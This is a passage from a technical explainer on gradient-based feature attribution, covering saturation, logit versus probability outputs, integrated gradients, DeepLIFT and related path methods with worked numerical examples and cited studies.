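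*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeats another standard example, the ReLU-based function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2. Its slope is 1 at x = 0 but zero at x = 2. A version that is flat at both ends is max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 2), which is 0 up to x = 1, climbs steadily to 1 at x = 2, and stays there.

| Function | Start and end | True change | Estimate from the start | Estimate from the end |
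|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−5x) | 0 to 1 | 0.993 | 5 | 0.034 |
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 0 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| σ(z) | −6 to 6 | 0.995 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 2) | 0 to 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the gradient at the start is too large, but it still shows that the feature has an effect. In the last two, the steep part lies between the ends, and the gradient at either end doesn't reveal it. The last row is the worst case because every higher derivative is also zero, so the second-order check that worked for the sigmoid gives no warning.

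The gradient at a flat end does not show whether the other end is flat too. Extrapolating from it predicts a change of 0.034 for the exponential and 0.030 for the sigmoid, but both outputs change by more than 0.99. Sarpong and Commey conclude that any purely local method is vulnerable to saturation. This is right, but the example with one flat end understates the problem of comparing a "no" with a "yes", because it suggests that taking the gradient at the other input would help.

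In much of the early evidence from real networks, the output appears to flatten at only one end of the path. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) brightened thirty photographs from black to normal intensity and recorded the network's softmax score for the class it finally chose. The score levelled off before full brightness for every image, and by about a fifth of full brightness for most. Miglani and colleagues faded in a photograph of a harvester from plain grey, and most of the rise in the logit came in the first third of the path. Both experiments start from a blank image, and the output begins to change soon after. There is no reason to expect such an early change when the path starts from a photograph that the network confidently assigns to another class.

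Sundararajan and colleagues found curves closer to the two-ended kind when they tested a language model. They gave it the first ten words of each of twenty passages and scaled the vectors representing those words from zero to full strength. For all but one passage, the probability of the next word started near zero, moved around in the middle and was flat at full strength.

In another example, the model gave the word "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". The gradient scores for the four preceding words added up to only 0.003, and the score for "more", the obvious clue, was slightly negative. The sigmoid's slope, p(1 − p), is 0.249 at this probability, which is almost its maximum, so the flatness must come from somewhere before the final softmax.

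## Using the logit instead of the probability

In the spam filter, the final sigmoid distorted the total of the scores but preserved the 4-to-1 split between links and capitalised words. The obvious remedy is to differentiate the logit instead of the probability, which removes output saturation, the flatness caused by the final sigmoid or softmax. It does not remove internal saturation, which arises in earlier layers and therefore also affects the logit.

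### One factor for every feature

As the chain rule showed for two classes,

∇p = p(1 − p)∇z

At any one input, output saturation shrinks every feature's score by the same factor, p(1 − p). The total is wrong, but the order of the features, their signs and their ratios stay the same. A saliency map rescaled so that its strongest pixel is white looks identical whether it is computed from the logit or the probability. The probability therefore works as well as the logit for ranking the features of one input by one gradient.

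The factor p(1 − p) causes problems when scores from different inputs are combined. Suppose a classifier's logit gradient is (1, 2) at an input with a logit of 0 and (10, 1) at an input with a logit of 6. The average logit gradient is (5.5, 1.5), so the first feature ranks first. For the probability, each gradient is multiplied by the factor, which is 0.25 at the first input and 0.00247 at the second. The average is then (0.137, 0.251), and the second feature ranks first, because the input the classifier is unsure about gets about 100 times as much weight as the other. Baehrens and colleagues averaged gradients of a probability to rank molecular substructures, so their ranking probably reflects mainly the compounds on which their classifier was undecided.

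Fixed thresholds cause a similar problem. In the comparison of emails a and b, the two features together account for the whole rise in probability, but their scores add up to only 0.066. A program that keeps only features with a score of at least 0.1 would discard both.

Rounding can destroy even the ranking. Many large models use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, in which the largest number below 1 is about 0.996. A logit of 7 gives a probability of 0.9991, which rounds to exactly 1. If the software then computes the slope as p(1 − p), the slope and every score are 0. A logit of −7 doesn't cause this problem because bfloat16 numbers are spaced much more closely near 0 than near 1.

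Some recent papers use the logit for these reasons. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which attributes a language model's output to its internal components, starts from logits because the gradient through the softmax vanishes when the model is very confident of the next word. In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) train classifiers to give similar explanations for a person whichever demographic group supplies the reference point. They compute these explanations from the logit to avoid saturation by the sigmoid. They also rescale each explanation to a standard length, which would cancel the common factor in a single gradient, but does not cancel it here because they average gradients over many points and the factor differs at each one.

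A user who can see only the probability p from a two-class model can still recover the logit, also called the log-odds, as z = log(p / (1 − p)). *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a text with two redundant cues for the same answer. Removing one cue might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The paper therefore explains the log-odds, after clipping probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999 because the logarithm diverges at 0 and 1.

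The log-odds scale exaggerates small changes in probabilities near zero. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91. According to the paper, this is likely to hurt explanations of less confident predictions, because its method also queries the model on texts with words removed, and some of those texts have probabilities close to zero.

### Several classes

With more than two classes, the softmax does more than rescale the gradient. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the gradient for class c:

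∇p_c = p_c(∇z_c − Σ p_k∇z_k)

The sum is the probability-weighted average of the logit gradients of all the classes, including c. A feature therefore raises p_c only if it raises z_c by more than this average. If it raises every logit equally, its score is zero.

Using the logit instead of the probability can reverse the ranking of two features. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for "cat", 0.39 for "dog" and 0.01 for "plane". One unit of fur raises both the cat logit and the dog logit by 2, and one unit of pointed ears raises only the cat logit, by 1. The gradient of the cat logit is (2, 1), so fur ranks first. To get the gradient of the cat probability, we subtract the probability-weighted average of the three logit gradients, which is 1.98 for fur and 0.6 for ears, and multiply the result by 0.6. Fur then scores 0.012 and ears score 0.24. Fur scores low because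 it is equally strong evidence for a dog, the only serious rival.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, have a more basic objection to explaining a single class's logit. Adding the same function g(x) to all the logits changes each logit's gradient by ∇g, but the softmax cancels g, so every probability stays the same at every input. One can therefore give a chosen class any logit gradient without changing the classifier's behaviour. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that logits and their gradients are meaningless individually. They suspect that logit maps usually look sensible because the logits also encode what typical images of a class look like, which is not the same as what separates that class from the others.

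*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) tests attributions by altering words and recording the softmax probability of the predicted word rather than its logit, because a change in one logit may mostly be a shift shared by the logits of the whole vocabulary.

This is a good argument against z_c alone, but it does not force anyone back to the saturated probability. The log-odds of class c are z_c − log Σ exp(z_k), where the sum now leaves out c, and a function added to all the logits cancels here as well. Their gradient is

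∇z_c − Σ α_k∇z_k, with α_k = p_k / (1 − p_c)

Multiplying the gradient of the log-odds by p_c(1 − p_c) gives ∇p_c, so the common-factor argument holds for any number of classes if the log-odds replace the logit. In the photograph example, α is 0.975 for "dog" and 0.025 for "plane", so the scores are 0.05 for fur and 1 for ears, the same ratio of 1 to 20 as before.

If the start point is a confident "dog" and the end point a confident "cat", the difference z_cat − z_dog is simpler still. It also stays the same when a constant is added to every logit, and it compares "cat" with "dog" at both points. The log-odds of "cat" nearly equal this difference at the dog image, where "dog" has almost all the remaining probability, but at the cat image the most likely alternative may be a third class.

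Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, proved that explaining the probability is equivalent to explaining this weighted contrast of logits. In one of their examples, a classifier given a photograph of a black-footed albatross assigned a probability of 0.731 to northern fulmar and 0.221 to albatross. They made heatmaps from the gradients at a late layer and blurred the areas that each heatmap marked as counting against "albatross", which should raise the albatross probability. That probability fell to 0.013 when they used the heatmap for the albatross logit, but rose to 0.835 when they used the heatmap for the probability.

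Using nine networks, they also nudged each pixel of 50,000 photographs in the direction of its gradient's sign. The probability gradient raised the correct class's probability and the networks' accuracy more than the logit gradient did. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) obtained similar results in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, but point out that a method that differentiates the probability is bound to do better on a test scored by the probability.

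Wang and Wang's blurring tests left out the most confident answers, because they used only images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. Eriksson and colleagues repeated one of the tests on images below that limit, where the top class's average probability relative to the runner-up was 0.985. When they kept only the areas with positive scores, it was 0.981 for the logit heatmaps and 0.979 for the softmax heatmaps. When they kept only the areas with negative scores, the two still differed somewhat, at 0.442 and 0.351. Eriksson and colleagues think that the gradients of many unlikely classes largely cancel in the weighted sum. That would make the plain logit an acceptable substitute for the log-odds for many confident "yes" answers. But the weights α_k add up to 1 however confident the classifier is, so a single standout rival class can still change the ranking.

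### The log-probability

Many people explain the logarithm of the probability, partly because its negative is the usual training loss for classifiers and language models. Since ∇log p = ∇p / p, the two-class gradient is

∇log p = (1 − p)∇z

The factor is close to 1 at a confident "no" and close to 0 at a confident "yes". For the pair of logits −6 and 6, the three outputs compare as follows:

| Output | Slope at −6 | Slope at 6 | Estimate from the start | Estimate from the end | True change |
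|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.995 |
| Log-probability | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 11.97 | 0.030 | 6 |
| Logit | 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The log-probability rises at almost the same rate as the logit up to the midpoint and then levels off. The first-order estimate is about twice the true change when the gradient is taken at the start point, but only half a percent of the true change when it is taken at the end point. The log-probability is therefore a reasonable output for gradients taken at a "no" but a poor one at a "yes".

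The end where the gradient vanishes matters in training-data attribution, which traces a language model's answer back to documents it learned from by comparing gradients. A document's gradient combines contributions from all its tokens (words or parts of words). *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows that the log-probability loss scales each token's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, so confidently predicted tokens contribute little. With the negative log-odds as the loss, the derivative with respect to the correct token's logit is always −1, so the contributions of these tokens are not scaled down.

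The log-probability and the probability must rank the features identically at a single input, because their gradients differ only by the factor p. Lerma and Lucas made heatmaps from one gradient and found barely visible differences between the two. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) seems to contradict this. It ranks prompt tokens by their influence on the model's next token and reports a rank correlation of only 0.47 between log-probability and probability, lower than the 0.57 between logit and log-probability. The paper attributes the disagreement to differing input gradients, but a plain single gradient would give a correlation of 1, so some other step in the procedure must be responsible.

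The choice of output could matter when a method averages gradients over several points, since the factors p(1 − p) and 1 − p vary between points and so weight them differently. Tests of such methods have given conflicting results about which output is best. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reported worse scores with the logit than with the probability in all nine combinations of data set and classifier. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which plants a trigger in the classifier so that the right answer is known, found that these methods do better with logits. Lerma and Lucas recommend the probability for these methods and the logit for methods that depend on one gradient and are prone to vanishing gradients.

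### What the logit does not repair

So far the logit has been linear, or at least well behaved. Now consider a logit that is flat in one of its features:

z = −6 + 12·min(1, x₁) + 0.5·x₂

The first feature raises the logit by 12 per unit until x₁ reaches 1 and has no effect after that. One ReLU can compute this, as in the earlier example that was flat at one end. Between the start point (0, 0) and the end point (2, 1), the logit rises from −6 to 6.5, so the classifier goes from a confident "no" to a confident "yes". Each feature's true contribution is unambiguous because the features act separately.

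| Change in the logit | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × difference, gradient at the start | 24 | 0.5 | 24.5 |
| Gradient × difference, gradient at the end | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True contribution | 12 | 0.5 | 12.5 |

At the end point, the gradient gives a nonzero score only to x₂, which supplied 4% of the change. Both the ranking and the total are wrong here, and changing the output function cannot correct the ranking. Switching from the probability to the logit multiplies the scores at the end point by 667, but the score of x₁ stays at 0.

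The average of the two estimates for x₁ is correct only because the bend lies exactly halfway. If x₁ went from 0 to 3, the start point would give 36 and the average would be 18, while the true contribution would still be 12. If the logit were also flat at the start, with min(1, max(0, x₁ − 0.5)) in place of min(1, x₁), both gradients would give 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so they would agree but be wrong about x₁.

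The Unofficial Google Data Science blog post *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes an example that shows both kinds of saturation in a real network. Inception, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, gave a photograph of a fireboat a "fireboat" probability of 0.999961. Gradient × input added up to only 0.000046, and the resulting map highlighted pixels below a bridge, seemingly unrelated to the boat.

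The post's figures are enough to remove the softmax's share of this error. Dividing 0.000046 by p(1 − p), which is about 0.000039, gives a first-order estimate of about 1.2 for the change in log-odds. The log-odds of the photograph are 10.2, and those of a black image are well below zero because its "fireboat" probability is close to 0. The true change is therefore more than 10, so the new estimate, though much better, still recovers less than an eighth of it.

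### Flat logits in real networks

Sundararajan and colleagues had already separated the two kinds of saturation in 2016. The softmax alone could not explain the flat scores of their thirty brightened photographs, because the pre-softmax scores levelled off too. The activations of the inner layers also levelled off, in that their distance from their values at full brightness stopped changing much. Some softmax scores flattened well below 1, where the softmax itself is not flat.

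Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the gradients of important features become small only after the network has learned those features well and the input is far from the decision boundary. This would explain why training doesn't prevent the flatness, even though flat units learn slowly. The choice of path probably also contributes. A good classifier should recognise a camera in a dim photograph, so some flatness with respect to brightness is desirable, but the output need not be as flat along a path from one photograph to another.

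Sundararajan and colleagues' best-known example is a photograph that Inception labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. The gradient map highlighted mostly areas to the left of the camera and above it. When they blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, and they concluded that the areas were irrelevant to the label. In log-odds, however, the rise is from 5.1 to 5.7, which is small but not negligible. Their map used absolute values, so it could not distinguish pixels that supported the label from pixels that counted against it. The ablation does show that the highlighted areas were not what led the network to label the photograph "reflex camera".

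Miglani and colleagues later measured the flatness of the logit on 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three networks. They recorded how far along the path from an all-zero input to the full image the logit first completed a given share of its total change:

| Network | 90% of the change | 99% of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 of the way | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

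In their harvester example, the gradient peaked where the logit was rising but stayed well above zero in the flat part. Individual pixels still had sizeable derivatives there, but their effects cancelled when all the pixels brightened together. Internal saturation in these networks can therefore leave a large gradient that points in a different direction, whereas in the two-feature example the gradient for x₁ is zero. The average cosine similarity between attributions from the flat and steep parts of the path was only 0.26 in Inception-v3 and 0.47 in VGG-19 (1 would mean the same direction).

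A flat logit matters less when the change to be explained is small. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, switched off single filters (each a group of neurons that responds to one pattern) in an Inception network and measured the drop in the pre-softmax score. Across 100 images, the product of gradient and activation had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured drops, compared with 0.79 for the paper's own method, which averages gradients along a path. The network has thousands of filters, so removing one changes much less than replacing the whole image. The test may also favor the gradient, because it appears to have covered only the ten filters that each method ranked highest. A filter with a large effect but a zero gradient would never have been among the gradient method's ten.

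There is less evidence on newer architectures. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) found that a path-averaging method failed to identify the relevant features for a Swin transformer, a newer type of image classifier. It suggested a long saturated stretch of the path as one of two possible causes, but did not measure this.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, measured gradients in the transformer language model GPT-2. They took one connection between two of its components and moved the activation in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on an altered prompt. The gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the line and differed from zero only in between, so a gradient taken at either prompt would not explain the difference in output between them. But the result concerns a single connection, sampled at only five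 steps. Zhang and colleagues also say they use either a difference in logits or a difference in probabilities as the output, but don't specify which they used here, so the final softmax may have caused part of the flatness.

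## Averaging the gradient along the path between the points

Switching to the logit does not help when the logit itself is flat at both inputs. The whole change then happens between the start point and the end point, so at least some of the gradients have to come from there. The integral that gave the remainder also shows how to combine them:

f(b) − f(a) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(a + tδ)·δ dt

### A score for each feature

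The dot product inside the integral has one term per feature. Integrating each term separately, and moving the constant δᵢ outside the integral, gives feature i the score

IGᵢ = δᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (at a + tδ) dt

The integral is the mean of the partial derivative along the line. Integrated gradients (IG) is therefore gradient × difference, with the gradient averaged along the path instead of taken at one end. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced it in 2016, along with their tests on brightened photographs. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan defended it with a set of axioms and pointed out that economists use the same formula, the Aumann–Shapley method, to divide the cost of a project among its participants.

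IG has the property of completeness, and the proof is short. Write F(t) = f(a + tδ) for the output after a fraction t of the way. By the chain rule,

F′(t) = Σ δᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ (at a + tδ)

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the IG scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives F(1) − F(0), which is f(b) − f(a).

The bends in a ReLU network rarely cause problems for IG, because the line usually crosses them at a few isolated points, which do not affect the integral. IG fails only if the line runs along a bend. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The two features are equal along this line, so the partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on it.

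From email a to email b, the spam filter's logit rises by 10 and its probability by 0.987, so the sigmoid's average slope is 0.0987. IG therefore attributes 0.789 to the four extra links and 0.197 to the twenty extra capitalised words, compared with 0.053 and 0.013 using the gradient at email a.

IG also handles internal saturation. Take the logit that was flat in x₁ at both ends:

z = −6 + 12·min(1, max(0, x₁ − 0.5)) + 0.5·x₂

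The gradients at (0, 0) and (2, 1) both give x₁ a score of 0. But along the line between these points, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 12 over the middle half, so its average is 6. Multiplying that average by the change in x₁, which is 2, gives the true contribution of 12.

When f is a probability, completeness can give a feature a lower score even though it adds more to the logit. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* gives an example where the logit is x₁ + x₂ and the start point is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. At (50, 0), x₁ gets a score of 0.5. At (100, 100), x₁ adds twice as much to the logit but gets only 0.25, because the probability still rises by only 0.5 and that rise is now split equally between x₁ and x₂. This is another reason to prefer the logit when comparing scores across inputs.

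### How many points are enough?

A computer can evaluate the gradient at only finitely many points. The usual procedure is:

1. Divide the line from a to b into m equal steps.
2. Compute the gradient at one point in each step.
3. Average the m gradients and multiply each entry by that feature's change, δᵢ.
4. Add up the scores and compare the total with f(b) − f(a). If the gap is too large, increase m.

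Sundararajan and colleagues take the far end of each step. The midpoint is another common choice, and with it the estimated rise in probability between logits of −6 and 6 is:

| Points | Spacing in logits | Estimated change (true change: 0.995) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.005 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.995 |

Five points are enough here, but not on a longer path. Between logits of −30 and 30, the probability rises by almost exactly 1, but five points give an estimate of 3.0 because one of them is at the steepest part of the curve. Four points give 0.017 because the nearest two are 7.5 logits from that part. With 25 points, the spacing is 2.4 logits again and the estimate is 1.009.

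The spacing between the points where the gradient is sampled has to be small compared with the width of the transition from "no" to "yes". For a sigmoid on a long path, a spacing of 3 logits gives an error of at most about 4%, and a spacing of 2 gives at most about 0.2%. In a deep network, nobody knows the width in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the true change, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

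Checking the gap in completeness is useful and takes little compute. It would catch every bad estimate above, but it tests only the total, and errors in different features can cancel. Suppose f is the sum of three sigmoids, each with its own feature, and their logits run from −30 to 30, −36 to 24 and −24 to 36. The correct score for each feature is 1, but five midpoints give 3.00 for the first and 0.06 for each of the other two. The total of 3.12 is within 4% of the true 3, although every individual score is badly wrong. It is safer to also double m and see whether the individual scores change.

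Placing the points unevenly can save computation. *Integrated Decision Gradients* first measures the output at evenly spaced points, then concentrates the gradient computations where the output rose most. In one example, 31 of the 50 points went into the first fifth of the path, where the logit climbed from 0 to 7.2. The average must then weight each gradient by the length of its step to match the formula. The method would still miss a rise and fall in the output between two of the initial evenly spaced points.

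### One finite slope per unit

DeepLIFT, the attribution method that lets users choose a reference, needs no sampling. It runs the network on both inputs and records how much each unit's input and output change. Its Rescale rule then gives each nonlinear unit the slope

(change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's input)

Ancona and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT can be computed by ordinary backpropagation, with these slopes in place of the derivatives of the nonlinear units. Linear layers keep their weights. If a unit's input hardly changes, DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. One backward pass gives all the scores, and they add up to the change in output.

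For a single sigmoid, the rule is exact because this slope is the average gradient that IG estimates by sampling. For the spam filter's probability, DeepLIFT and IG both attribute 0.789 to links and 0.197 to capitalised words.

In larger networks, the result can depend on how someone wrote the network down. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input:

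- Network 1: max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
- Network 2: max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

Both networks output 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (3, 1). In network 1, the outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so its slope is ½. The changes of 3 in x₁ and 1 in x₂ therefore give scores of 1.5 and −0.5. In network 2, the outer ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so its slope is 1. The inner units change by 2 and 1, so the scores are 2 and −1. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks because it uses only the gradients of f, which are the same for both.

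The chain rule holds for finite differences in a chain of units with one input each, because the intermediate changes cancel. Sundararajan and colleagues say it does not hold for finite differences and blame this for the problem, but the problem arises when a unit has several inputs. The Rescale rule in effect assumes that these inputs change in step with each other. They do in network 1, where both inner units start to rise at once. In network 2, the unit max(0, x₁ − 1) stays at zero for the first third of the line while the other is already rising.

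Whether averaging improves on a single gradient depends on how much the network saturates. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* reports a test that tried to turn one handwritten digit into another by erasing up to a fifth of the pixels, chosen by each method's scores. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which suggests that saturation was uncommon in that network. Using ten intervals instead of five made little difference.

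### Do the flat stretches belong in the average?

IG gives every part of the line the same weight. If the output rises quickly and then stays flat, most of the gradients in the average come from the flat part. To measure the effect of this, Miglani and colleagues cut the path for each of their 2,500 photographs where the logit had completed 90% of its change, and computed a separate attribution map for each part. The two maps add up to the full IG map. The table gives the vector length of the flat part's map relative to that of the steep part's map, and the cosine similarity of each to the full map.

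| Network | Length, flat relative to steep | Similarity of steep part to full map | Similarity of flat part to full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 2.48 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

In all three networks, the full map therefore looks more like the flat part's map than the steep part's. Even with the cut at 99% of the change, the flat part's map was 1.57 times as long as the steep part's in Inception-v3, but only 0.76 times as long in VGG-19.

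At first sight this conflicts with completeness, by which the scores from the steep part must add up to 90% of the change and those from the flat part to only 10%. But completeness limits the sum of the scores, not their size, and scores with opposite signs cancel in the sum while remaining visible in the map. Take an image with two pixels whose logit rises by 10:

| Part of the path | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
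|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Flat | 10 | −9 | 1 |
| Whole | 16 | −6 | 10 |

The flat part's map is twice as long as the steep part's. Its similarity to the full map is 0.93, compared with 0.68 for the steep part's map. Pixel 2 contributes positively while the logit is rising but ends up with a negative score.

Miglani and colleagues think the flat part of the path adds mostly noise. They blacked out pixels one way from the highest score down and the other way from the lowest up, then measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the scores better separate the pixels that matter from those that don't. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 with the steep part alone, 0.249 with full IG and 0.157 with the flat part alone. The three areas fell in the same order for the other two networks. The steep part's map also changed least when they added slight noise to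 the image.

This is decent evidence about photographs that fade in from a blank image, but it doesn't justify discarding flat stretches in general. If one feature raises the logit by 5 while another lowers it by 5 over the same stretch, the output stays flat even though both features contribute. For f = x₁ − x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), IG correctly gives 1 and −1, while a method that ignores flat stretches gives 0 and 0. The cut at 90% also doesn't suit a path from a confident "no" to a confident "yes", because the first flat stretch would remain in the part that is supposed to be steep.

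Averaging the gradient of the probability instead of the logit has a similar effect without any cut. This multiplies each logit gradient by p(1 − p), which shrinks it wherever the classifier is confident, at both ends of the path, and the scores still add up to the change in probability. Miglani and colleagues caution that this does not always work. If the probability levels off at 0.6, the factor there is 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25, so the flat stretch keeps nearly all its influence.

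### Changing the weights or the path

Integrated decision gradients (IDG) replaces the cut with a continuous weight. It multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing at that point of the path:

IDGᵢ = δᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (at a + tδ) · F′(t) dt

Where the output is flat, F′(t) is zero, so the gradient there gets no weight. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (IDG) compared this weighting with IG and three other path methods on 5,000 photographs, using three networks and four tests. IDG scored best in all twelve comparisons. The deletion test blacks out pixels from the highest attribution score down and averages the remaining softmax score, so lower is better. On ResNet-101, IDG reached 0.108, compared with 0.148 for the steep part alone and 0.181 for IG.

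The price is completeness. Adding up the IDG scores gives

∫₀¹ F′(t)² dt

which is generally not the change in output. For the spam filter's logit, F′(t) is 10 throughout, so the scores are 80 for links and 20 for capitalised words. They add up to 100, though the logit rises by 10. *Integrated Decision Gradients* lists completeness among the method's properties, on condition that the output never falls and the path never turns back, but the spam filter meets both conditions. One could rescale the scores to the right total. But with or without rescaling, the IDG scores for the sum of two models generally differ from the sum of the two models' scores, whereas with IG the two are equal. The reason is that IDG multiplies one derivative of f by another, so doubling the output quadruples every score before rescaling.

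IDG scores also don't depend on the direction of the comparison. Swapping a and b reverses the signs of both δᵢ and F′(t), so their product stays the same. Each feature therefore gets the same score whether the path runs from "no" to "yes" or from "yes" to "no", whereas IG reverses every sign. If the output falls along part of the path, a feature that pushes it down there gets a positive contribution to its score. The deletion test would not reveal a wrong total, because it uses only the ranking of the pixels.

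Another approach replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the network. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) starts from the image to be explained and a reference photograph from another class. It alters the image in small steps, each of which brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer closer to those of the reference. It then goes back along the path, at each step multiplies the gradient of the original class's score by the change in the pixels, and adds up the products. Since every step moves the image towards the other class, the output falls quickly and little of the path lies in flat regions.

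In a deletion test on ImageNet photographs, IG² scored 0.115 and ordinary IG from a black image scored 0.205 (lower is better). But IG from real photographs of other classes scored 0.116, so most of that gain seems to come from the choice of reference, not the path. In the matching test, which adds pixels instead of deleting them, IG² scored 0.656, clearly ahead of the other two at 0.557 and 0.476 (higher is better).

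With IG², the user doesn't control the second point of the comparison. The path usually ends at an altered version of the original image rather than at the reference photograph, and the scores add up to the difference in output between the original and the altered version. In one of Zhuo and Ge's examples, the function is max(x₁, x₂ − 1), the input is (3, 3) and the reference is (0, 0), but the path ends at (0, 1). Someone who wants to know why two particular photographs get different answers would therefore usually get an explanation for a different pair.

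Sundararajan and colleagues warned against making reference images by adversarial perturbation because artefacts of the perturbation can enter the scores. Zhuo and Ge construct their reference image with the same kind of optimisation as adversarial attacks, though they don't keep the change imperceptibly small, and they argue that matching a real photograph's activations keeps the result realistic. Another drawback is that their method relies on an inner layer, so two networks with identical outputs but different second-to-last layers can produce different paths, much as rewriting a network can change DeepLIFT's scores.

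Guided IG, which both papers test as a competing method, moves the features with the smallest partial derivatives first. It keeps the two chosen points, so the scores still add up to the difference in the model's output between them. EAP-GP applies a model-dependent path to language models.

### Unnatural inputs and divided credit

A straight line between two inputs can pass through inputs unlike anything in the training data. A blend of two photographs, for example, looks like a double exposure, although a photograph faded towards black is still a plausible dim photograph. The split among the features may then reflect how the network happens to treat images it never learned to handle. Checking the total can't detect this, because completeness holds whatever the gradient is at those inputs.

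Changing the features one at a time can be worse than following a straight line. Sarpong and Commey consider data in which two features are always equal, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) keeps the features equal, but a path that changes one feature first has to pass through (1, 0) or (0, 1).

Different paths also divide the credit differently. Suppose a classifier has the logit z = −6 + 12·x₁·x₂ and therefore needs both features for a "yes". From (0, 0) to (1, 1), the logit rises from −6 to 6:

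| Path | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁ changes first, then x₂ | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| x₂ changes first, then x₁ | 12 | 0 | 12 |

All three satisfy completeness. Averaging over every possible order in which the features can change gives the Shapley value, which is 6 and 6 here. The Shapley value does not always match the straight-line result. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two on min(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 3). Along the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller feature, so IG gives it the full change of 1 and gives x₂ nothing. The Shapley value gives each feature ½. They call preferring either result "somewhat subjective", which seems right, because IG reflects which feature limited the output, while the Shapley value reflects that the output could not have risen without both.

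They preferred IG partly because it takes less computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so changing them one at a time in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

### Is integrated gradients the only reasonable choice?

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued mathematically for the straight line. They stated that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, give zero to irrelevant features, add when models add, and do not depend on how the network is written. They then stated that IG is the only path method that treats interchangeable features equally. Both steps were flawed. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) gave counterexamples to the first, and Lerma and Lucas gave counterexamples to the second. A path method can use a straight path whenever two features have the same start and end values, and a bent path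 in all other cases. This method treats interchangeable features equally but is not IG.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the argument by changing the requirements. They proved that each of four sets singles out IG:

| Methods considered | Requirements that only IG meets |
|---|---|
| Methods that follow a single path on which no feature turns back | Equal scores for interchangeable features with equal values; scores that do not depend on units |
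| All methods with a start point | Completeness; additivity; independence from units; no negative scores if the output never falls on the way; credit in proportion to size when the output depends only on the features' sum |
| All methods with a start point | Completeness; additivity; zero for irrelevant features; at least as much credit per unit of change for a feature whose derivative is at least as large everywhere |
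| All methods with a start point, smooth functions only | A fixed split for products of powers; scores that converge when Taylor polynomials converge to the function |

For networks with ReLUs, the third set needs either the rule against negative scores or a version of the derivative rule that also works at bends.

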